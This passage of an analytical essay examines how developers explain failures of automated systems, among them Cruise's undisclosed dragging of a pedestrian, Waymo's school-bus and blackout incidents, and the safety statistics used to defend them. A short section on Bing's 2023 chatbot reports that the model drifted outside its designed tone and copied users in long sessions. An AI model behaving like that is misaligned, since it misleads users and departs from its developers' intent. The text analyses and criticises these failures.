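Reporters also watched a slowed-down, 21-second video that ended around when the robotaxi reached the woman. Interviewees said that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, had wanted to avoid showing her injuries. That is a decent reason to cut a video, but it doesn't justify leaving the dragging out of the written account. Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) described footage of her bouncing off the first car's windscreen into the robotaxi's path, and quoted Cruise's claim that its car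 "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". According to Exponent, the car had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by the time it hit her, which cut its kinetic energy by about 5%, and it braked hard only afterwards.

Some of the internal messages appear in the report only as images, several of which the software engineer and blogger Dan Luu transcribed. In one, the chief operating officer told Vogt and other leaders that the car had moved on by one or two vehicle lengths. Vogt replied by suggesting they simulate what the robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful". The chief operating officer suspected that the robotaxi would have stopped and never hit the pedestrian.

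He may well have been right, but the simulation would have replaced the Nissan's driver and left the robotaxi's conduct unexamined, including the second movement he had just reported. Luu thinks a blog post that Cruise published on 24 October and later deleted included a video of this simulation.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise planned to play the full video at its briefings on 3 October and answer any questions. Staff preparing to meet NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, expected to be asked why the car had moved again, which was described in notes of their discussion as the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting the video kept freezing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later it filed a written report on a form that required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The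 report described the Nissan's collision and the robotaxi's, but not the dragging.

The next briefing was for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars. Most of the Cruise staff who attended told Quinn Emanuel they had played the full video, though with interruptions. The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive, but both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging.

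The officials did ask whether the robotaxi should have anticipated the first collision. Afterwards Cruise's deputy general counsel complained to a colleague that the DMV seemed to believe "we should predict another vehicle will hit and run and brake accordingly", and the two agreed that this was an "insane hypothetical". The officials' question was about where an account of the crash should start, and Exponent later listed the failure to anticipate the collision among the contributing factors. The deputy general counsel added a "bigger concern", that no regulator had "really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Cruise did not contact the DMV that day to correct this.

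The video played without trouble in a later meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the second movement and asked to see it again. This suggests that the full video could show people what had happened if they were able to watch it, but it was a poor substitute for one sentence saying that the car had dragged her.

In its second report to NHTSA, filed eight days after the crash, Cruise said that there were no updates. A paralegal had asked colleagues for news and misread a reply about the woman's medical condition as covering everything. By then Forbes had reported the dragging, citing a local politician. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its written crash reports to NHTSA until November, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account. In a separate recall notice covering 950 vehicles, Cruise said that new software would have kept the car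 stationary on 2 October. This was an upward counterfactual about Cruise's own system, and much more useful to an engineer than a simulation of the robotaxi in the Nissan's place.

### Penalties for the missing sentence

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said it did so because the cars' behaviour posed a danger and the company had failed to disclose the pullover.

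The later fines concerned disclosure. NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 because Cruise had failed to report the crash fully (Chapman 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the matter reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, a trial lawyers' publication. Cruise also paid $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), up from the $75,000 it had first offered.

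In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A three-year deferred prosecution agreement required Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Prosecutors could pursue the charge if Cruise broke the agreement.

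Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, had concluded ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. The two outcomes don't flatly contradict each other, because the firm's defence of Cruise's good faith rested mainly on its attempts to show the video, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. The evidence had also changed, since Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents when it reported. Still, a reader who had relied on the firm's conclusion about intent would have been surprised by what Cruise later admitted.

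### Tempe and Mountain View, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The next day Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or the car was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The police then released dashboard video in which she emerges from the dark just before the car hits her.

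In its 2019 report, the NTSB began its account much earlier. Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a feature intended to prevent false alarms then delayed its response by one second.

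Uber employed a safety operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

Visual Expert, a human-factors site, disagrees. It argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg and that prosecutors should not have charged the operator. It warns that videos showing only the last moment of a longer event encourage people to blame whoever was at the controls. The police chief drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody could have done much. A clip that starts too late can evidently mislead in either direction, even when the person interpreting it doesn't work for the company.

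Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete divider, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla published two posts within a week. In the first, it attributed the crash's severity to a damaged crash attenuator, a barrier meant to crumple and absorb impact. An earlier collision had crushed the attenuator, and nobody had replaced it. In the second, Tesla pointed out that Huang had received warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash, and that he had had a clear view of the divider for about five seconds.

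The NTSB's investigation broadly supported these facts but added other important ones. Huang had received the warnings more than 15 minutes before the crash. Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards the divider, and the car had accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds.

In 2020 the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering, which it blamed on the system's limitations, and to Huang's failure to respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relying too much on the system. The board also criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers as ineffective. It agreed that the broken attenuator had worsened Huang's injuries, but the attenuator did not explain why the car hit the divider. Tesla's first post therefore reasonably explained why the crash was so severe, but readers could easily take it as an explanation of why the crash happened.

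The NTSB objected before it issued its final report. In April 2018, it removed Tesla as a party to the investigation, a status that lets a company assist the investigators if it leaves the release of information to them. The agency said Tesla had published information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had decided to withdraw.

### From what moment, and for which part of the harm?

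A claim that a crash was unavoidable can leave out when it became unavoidable and which part of the harm the claim covers. Cruise's claim was nearly true of the first impact if we count from when the woman landed in the lane, but it was false of the dragging from any starting point. In Tempe, the police chief's answer depended on starting from when Herzberg became visible on a dark video. In Mountain View, the attenuator accounted for part of the injury but not for the car's steering.

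Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has made a claim that outsiders can't test in this way. On 17 January 2026 one of its cars hit the opening door of a parked vehicle, perhaps slightly injuring the hand of the driver who was getting out. Koopman quotes the company as saying that the driver had "suddenly opened their door into the path of the robotaxi", and that its car had tried to avoid the door "but contact was unavoidable". He reports that Zoox is not releasing video. The company may be right, since a door can open faster than any car can stop.

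In its statement, Zoox seems to consider only what the robotaxi could have done once the door began to open. A careful driver might have slowed down or moved over earlier, on seeing someone finish parking or sit behind the wheel of a parked car. Zoox could let others judge by publishing the video along with the robotaxi's speed, its distance from the parked vehicle when the door began to move, and the gap it had left to the side. Footage of the seconds before the door moved would show whether there was any warning, and footage of the seconds after contact would show whether the robotaxi stayed where it was.

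## Does a good average safety record answer for a single failure?

A good average record can show that a fleet does less harm overall than human drivers would, but not whether a particular failure was preventable or whether the fleet handles one kind of situation badly. Companies still cite the average after a failure. On 5 December 2025, Waymo said it would recall its software because its robotaxis had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In the same statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers".

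That figure was about right. Through December 2025, Waymo counted five crashes involving its driverless cars in which a pedestrian was hurt, where average human drivers would have had 66 over the same distance. But none of the school bus incidents had ended in a collision, so they weren't in the count, and more incidents like them wouldn't have changed the figure.

By June 2026 the count had risen to seven crashes, compared with 93 for human drivers. The crash involving the girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven. The number of other crashes, whether six or 92, doesn't affect whether the car should have approached her school more slowly.

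### The evidence on robotaxi crashes

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

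The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. During those years NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contacts, while the figures for human drivers include only crashes in police records. So the three researchers read the narrative of every robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They accepted any answer that two of them agreed on and discussed the remaining cases.

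The analysis started with 977 separate incidents from all robotaxi companies. It excluded about a quarter because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or the event was barely a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car. It classified 159 of the remaining 736 as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. The mileage figure, about 50 million miles, came from Waymo, the only company that published enough mileage data for a comparison.

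The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They could also roughly check their judgments against the companies' reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers had called reportable and in 16% of those they had not.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
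|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The overall result is much more certain, and it doesn't depend on Waymo having driven mostly in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

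The study provides little evidence about rarer kinds of crash. It includes three reportable Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo might have been much better or much worse than human drivers around cyclists. Waymo has since driven far more, and its own figures through June 2026 show nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

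Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers didn't have the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury figures without showing better driving.

### How the choice of comparison moves the figure

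Waymo's own published comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, shows 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 82% figure is almost the same as the IIHS result, but the underlying crash rates are higher. Waymo gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for humans, whereas Teoh and colleagues give 0.28 and 1.49.

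Part of the gap comes from reporting thresholds. Waymo counts any alleged injury to anyone in the crash. It also raises the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, since a robotaxi company has to report its own crashes, but it helps Waymo. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

Using different thresholds for which crashes count can reverse the result of a comparison with human drivers. The IIHS data include 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads, most of them trivial. Counting all 372 gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers felt sure a person would have reported gives 0.5 per million miles, which is 88% less. Neither comparison is fair, but both use real data, and a critic or a press officer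 could quote either.

The human baseline also depends on the area chosen. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Their "San Francisco" includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Waymo's approach matches its driving more closely. It also produces a larger reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco, 90% compared with the about 76% that the IIHS injury rates imply.

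Both comparisons leave out motorways, because Waymo had driven few or no driverless miles on them. People usually crash less per mile on motorways than on city streets, so including motorway miles would have lowered the human baseline crash rate and made Waymo look worse for a reason unrelated to how its cars drive.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this baseline as a measure of change from the status quo, and it is probably the right one for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis. Waymo can't produce a similar crash rate for NIEON, its modelled attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. It cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety features. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower than for those models and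 88% lower than for all human-driven cars, so the harder baseline made little difference to the result.

Waymo's cars very likely crash much less than human drivers do on the same streets. But Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human one does not make a deployment "safe", and Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" in a separate review before each release.

### Why Tesla's averages are harder to read

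Tesla has used averages in the same way on weaker grounds. In its second post after Walter Huang's death in Mountain View in 2018, it reported one death per 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware, compared with one per 86 million across all vehicles in the United States. The first figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off, so the comparison is between fairly new, expensive cars and all vehicles on the road. It provides little evidence about the safety of Autopilot, which steered Huang's car towards the divider.

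Tesla has also long published the miles driven per crash with Autopilot engaged, alongside figures for its cars without it and for American traffic as a whole. Differences in road type can distort this comparison. Suppose that drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, with or without driver assistance. If people do 90% of their assisted driving on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. If they do 30% of their unassisted driving there, the unassisted rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. The assisted rate is 58% lower even though the system prevents no crashes.

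Comparing motorway miles only with motorway miles would remove that error, but supervision would remain a problem. When a Tesla driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the miles still count towards the system's record and no crash is recorded. Drivers may also switch the system off when the road gets difficult, which moves the riskiest miles into the other group. The resulting rate measures the car and an attentive driver together. A low rate could be a good reason to use the system while watching the road, but it isn't evidence about how the system would drive alone. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only Waymo's driverless miles.

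### A fault hidden in 1% of the miles

Even a fair average can hide a serious fault. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles and has 128 crashes where human drivers would have had 400, making it 68% safer. But in one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of its miles, the fleet crashes five times as often as people do. For simplicity, this example assumes that people crash at the same rate in that situation as elsewhere.

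| | Miles (millions) | Human crashes | Fleet crashes | Fleet compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The badly handled situation | 1 | 4 | 20 | 5 times as many |
| Everything else | 99 | 396 | 108 | 73% fewer |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 128 | 68% fewer |

If the company repaired the fault so that the fleet did as well in that situation as everywhere else, the headline figure would rise from 68% to 73%, a change few readers would notice. In principle, the fleet could crash 32 times as often as people do in that situation and still be 68% safer overall, if it never crashed anywhere else.

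Counting crashes in the situation separately would expose the fault, but only after enough driving. When the fleet has covered 5 million miles, only 50,000 of them have been in the situation. The company should expect one crash there, compared with 0.2 for human drivers over the same distance, and one crash could easily be bad luck. The details of the first crash are therefore valuable, because an engineer who finds out why it happened may discover the fault years before it shows up in the statistics.

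### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an ordinary two-lane road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side.

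NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. NHTSA took the mileage, which companies usually cite to reassure people, as a reason to expect more failures.

Waymo explained the failure in the recall notice it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software might classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo's engineers identified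 the fault in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The notice covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations and no collisions.

A long average can also reflect earlier software rather than the release that failed. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, before the faulty release existed.

Austin's school district used cameras on its buses to document 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, and asked the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off. Government Technology quotes the district's letter, which describes a Waymo passing a bus while a student was still in the road. In Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would agree to the district's request. According to the district's police chief, Waymo declined the request.

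The district also told NHTSA about five passes in November that came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In January it was still confident of this (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026), although the district had by then counted about two dozen incidents.

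One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one given in the recall notice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* adds that many of the videos show Waymos that never visibly stopped or slowed, which the recall notice doesn't explain either.

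### Better or worse than people around school buses?

Waymo may have had evidence for its claim. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall notice gives no figures. Koopman made his own estimate and reached the opposite conclusion. Austin had caught Waymos 24 times, equal to 12% of the 200 cars he estimated were in the local fleet. The school district had issued just over 7,000 violations to all drivers, equal to roughly 1% of the area's cars. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* used a smaller fleet and a larger area, and found Waymo 65 times worse.

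Both estimates divide by the number of vehicles, which makes robotaxis look worse because they drive all day while most private cars are parked. A rough calculation per mile gives a very different answer. Waymo drove about 10 million miles in Austin in 2025. If it drove half of them in the autumn term, its 24 passes work out to about 5 per million miles. People drive about 9.4 billion miles a year on the Austin area's ordinary roads, or 3.5 billion in a term, so their 7,000 passes work out to about 2 per million miles.

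A national baseline reverses the result. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is about 13 illegal passes per million miles.

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per vehicle, School Transportation News | 1 in 4 | 1 in 263 | 65 times worse |
| Per vehicle, Koopman | 12% | about 1% | 12 times worse |
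| Per million miles, Austin violations | about 5 | about 2 | over twice as bad |
| Per million miles, national survey | about 5 | about 13 | over twice as good |

The two per-mile rows are crude. The school district covers only part of the Austin area, so the true local rate for people is higher than 2, and perhaps as high as Waymo's. The national estimate probably includes many passes that would never lead to a ticket. We need to know how often each kind of driver illegally passes a stopped school bus when it meets one. Nobody has published that rate for Waymo, so neither its claim to outperform people around school buses nor Koopman's claim that it is far worse has been proven.

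Koopman makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on a ratio. About 98% of the drivers ticketed in Austin that term did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars run the same software, so the fleet is in effect one driver, and it kept repeating the offence. He thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in *each* situation, and should stay out of situations where it isn't.

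Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Smart Cities Dive in a statement that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. This seems right as advice on whether to allow robotaxis at all, since banning a fleet for one weakness would bring back the crashes it prevents elsewhere. But Austin's school district wasn't asking for a ban, and Waymo could have kept its cars off the roads for a few hours on school days while retaining most of their average safety benefit.

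Recalls also address specific situations. Waymo filed two more in 2026, one because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on higher-speed roads, and the other because they might drive into closed freeway construction zones. Both repairs were necessary despite the company's good average safety record.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved a school bus safety problem. Most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. It treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.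 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

Neither statement includes an exposure figure. NHTSA's statement shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have helped. Waymo replaced the faulty release after only about two months of wide use, and the period since then is much longer. Waymo has also been driving more, and its total mileage in Austin roughly doubled between December 2025 and June 2026. Waymo's statement covers a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It also counts citations, which depend on whether a camera or a police officer saw the car.

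## When is "edge case" an explanation?

A developer who calls a failure an edge case may mean that the situation was rare, unforeseeable, outside the conditions the system was built for, or known to the developer but unsolved. These claims need different evidence, and they don't all excuse the developer.

To show that a situation is rare, a developer needs to report how often it arises and how much use of the system that count covers. The developer also has to describe the situation fairly, because any event is unique if described narrowly enough. A girl crossing in front of the last of five queuing cars on 24th Street will never happen again in exactly that form, but it is also an example of a child stepping out from between cars, which drivers often encounter.

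Rare events can be foreseeable. San Francisco seldom has a large earthquake, yet business owners there know that one could come. A developer that calls a failure unforeseeable has to show that nothing like it appeared in its own tests and records, in other companies' published failures, or in ordinary experience.

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work. A developer who claims that a failure fell outside the domain needs a document, written before the failure, that defines the domain's boundary. Waymo gives California regulators a map of its domain in Northern California, and the DMV, which licenses its cars, approved a larger area on 21 November 2025. The map shows where the cars may drive, but not whether they can handle a power cut there. If a car was outside its domain when it failed, the developer also has to explain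 why nothing kept it inside.

When the developer knew about a problem but had not solved it, the relevant evidence is a record of who judged the risk acceptable, how large they thought it was, and what they did to limit it in the meantime. Accepting a known risk can be reasonable, but calling the failure an "edge case" hides that somebody chose to accept it.

### How rare failures add up

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. A rate of one in a million is negligible for a small service but not for a large one.

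| Uses per day | Failures at one in a million | Failures at one in 7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | one every 100 days | one every two years |
| 1 million | 1 a day | one a week |
| 100 million | 100 a day | 14 a day |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a day | 143 a day |

The same arithmetic applies to cars. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once in 83 years. Waymo's fleet, which was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, would have encountered it about twice a week.

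Different rare situations also add up. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the great many uncommon situations that each make up a tiny share of the total. Suppose a search engine handles 10,000 kinds of question badly and each kind makes up one query in a million. Any one of them looks like an edge case, but together they make up 1% of all queries.

Testing is a slow way to eliminate many rare failures. If the developer tries 100,000 randomly chosen queries before launch, the chance that a particular kind of badly handled query turns up at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 9.5%. The test would reveal about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if the developer fixed them all, the share of badly handled queries would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. If the service then received 100 million queries on its first day, each remaining kind would come up about 100 times.

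Robotaxis also face a long tail of rare cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars repeatedly encountering new and unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 American cities.

### Google's one in 7 million

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, putting AI-generated summaries above the ordinary search results. Within days people were sharing bad ones. The most famous suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, advice that PPC Land, a marketing news site, traces to an old forum post. Liz Reid, then Google's head of Search, responded on 30 May in a Google blog post titled *AI Overviews*.

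Reid wrote that overviews had broken Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. That rate covers policy violations rather than all errors. Google defined a violation as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so an overview that gives the wrong date for a battle would be inaccurate but not a violation. Reid did not state whether the glue advice counted as a violation. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found. Because it counts unique queries, it presumably treats a question that a million people asked as a single query.

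Reid gave no number for accuracy, which was what people were complaining about. She wrote that Google's tests had found AI Overviews "on par with" featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from web pages, but she gave no accuracy rate for those either. A hurried reader could easily think that one overview in 7 million was wrong.

Reid applied the term "data void" to one query, "How many rocks should I eat?", meaning that the web had little good material on the topic. She wrote that practically nobody had asked this before the screenshots spread, and she invited readers to check on Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a phrase. Search data is better evidence of rarity than most developers offer. Few websites had discussed the question seriously, and the overview linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

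The data void explains why Google's system had nothing good to summarise, but the system could have shown no summary. Google later took this approach by improving its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview. The queries did not stay rare either, because a query that almost nobody has typed can become popular within hours once someone posts a funny answer to it.

The glue advice was a different kind of failure. Cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem, and there is plenty of sensible advice about it online. Reid attributed such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", which a search company has to expect. She also acknowledged that misread queries, misread nuances of language and a shortage of good information cause problems in other Search features. Google therefore knew about these kinds of error before it launched AI Overviews,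 even if it had not anticipated this particular answer.

Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts that could mislead. It also showed fewer overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* reports that the analytics company BrightEdge saw their share of queries fall from 11% to 7% in June 2024. With the same number of searches and an unchanged error rate, this drop alone would have cut bad overviews by about 36%. Google later made the feature a permanent part of Search. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, now says that overviews "can and will make mistakes", which describes a long tail more plainly than anything in the 2024 post.

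### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft had offered a similar explanation in February 2023, about a week after it released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". According to Microsoft, very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

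Microsoft claimed that the problem was rare, but it didn't give the share of conversations that reached 15 questions or the share of those that went wrong. It did report that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were positive. Its phrase "most of you" would be accurate even if four in ten users ran into the problem.

Long conversations were also easy to foresee, because Microsoft had built a product for holding conversations, and a tester can ask 15 questions in a few minutes. The company had more reason to be surprised by what the conversations were for. It wrote that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". If its testers mostly asked the sort of thing people ask a search engine, they could have missed how the model behaves when someone wants to chat for two hours, as a few users did.

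Microsoft could have tested its explanation by plotting the share of bad replies against the number of questions already asked. If conversation length was the cause, the line should be nearly flat at first and then climb. Instead, Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns, intending to raise the limit later. Such a limit is a sensible first response, but it keeps users away from the condition that produces the fault without repairing the fault.

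By September 2023 the limit was 30 turns. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft wrote that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", according to Search Engine Roundtable, a site covering the search industry. This is some evidence that very long conversations are rare, but it came after months of limits, and it doesn't show that 15-turn conversations are rare. Microsoft was by then allowing conversations twice as long as those it had blamed, so it had either found another way to control the chatbot's tone or come to think that length mattered less.

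### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymos stopped mid-ride across the city, and videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Waymo gave its own explanation three days later.

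Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, and states that "an event of this magnitude presented a unique challenge". Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a "confirmation check" before crossing. So many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo wrote that it had set up these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in "smaller outages".

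A system can work in every small outage and then fail badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If an outage produces 30 requests a minute, no lasting backlog forms. If the company then doubles its fleet and the same outage produces 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a car that requests help then will wait half an hour for an answer.

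Success in smaller outages was therefore poor evidence of how the cars would handle a large one. Waymo could not control the size of the power cut, but it knew how many cars it had, roughly how often a car asks for help at a dark light, and how many people could answer those requests. It could have estimated in advance when the requests would overwhelm its staff. The situation was rare, but Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed for them. It apparently had not worked out what would happen when hundreds of cars met them at the same time.

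Waymo also said that its cars had "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that day. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from that figure without knowing how many times a car got stuck. Even a low rate could have caused a lot of trouble, because one stopped car can hold up everybody behind it. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which may be hard to sort out if the company treats each car as independent. Multiplying the failure rate by exposure still gives the right average number of failures when they cluster, but it doesn't show that many could happen on the same day.

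Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, argued that after a mishandled blackout regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could cut the power and block roads at the same time, when ambulances most need clear streets.

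Despite the appeal to scale, Waymo's post is more useful than Google's or Microsoft's. Waymo identified the procedure that failed, admitted that its cars contributed to the congestion, and explained that the procedure dated from when the fleet was smaller. It also promised to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

### The freeway construction zones

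On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It then filed a recall and attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

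Waymo's recall filings make it hard to call these entries unforeseen. The spring entries below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn entries come from the November recall report, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed zones or lanes | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
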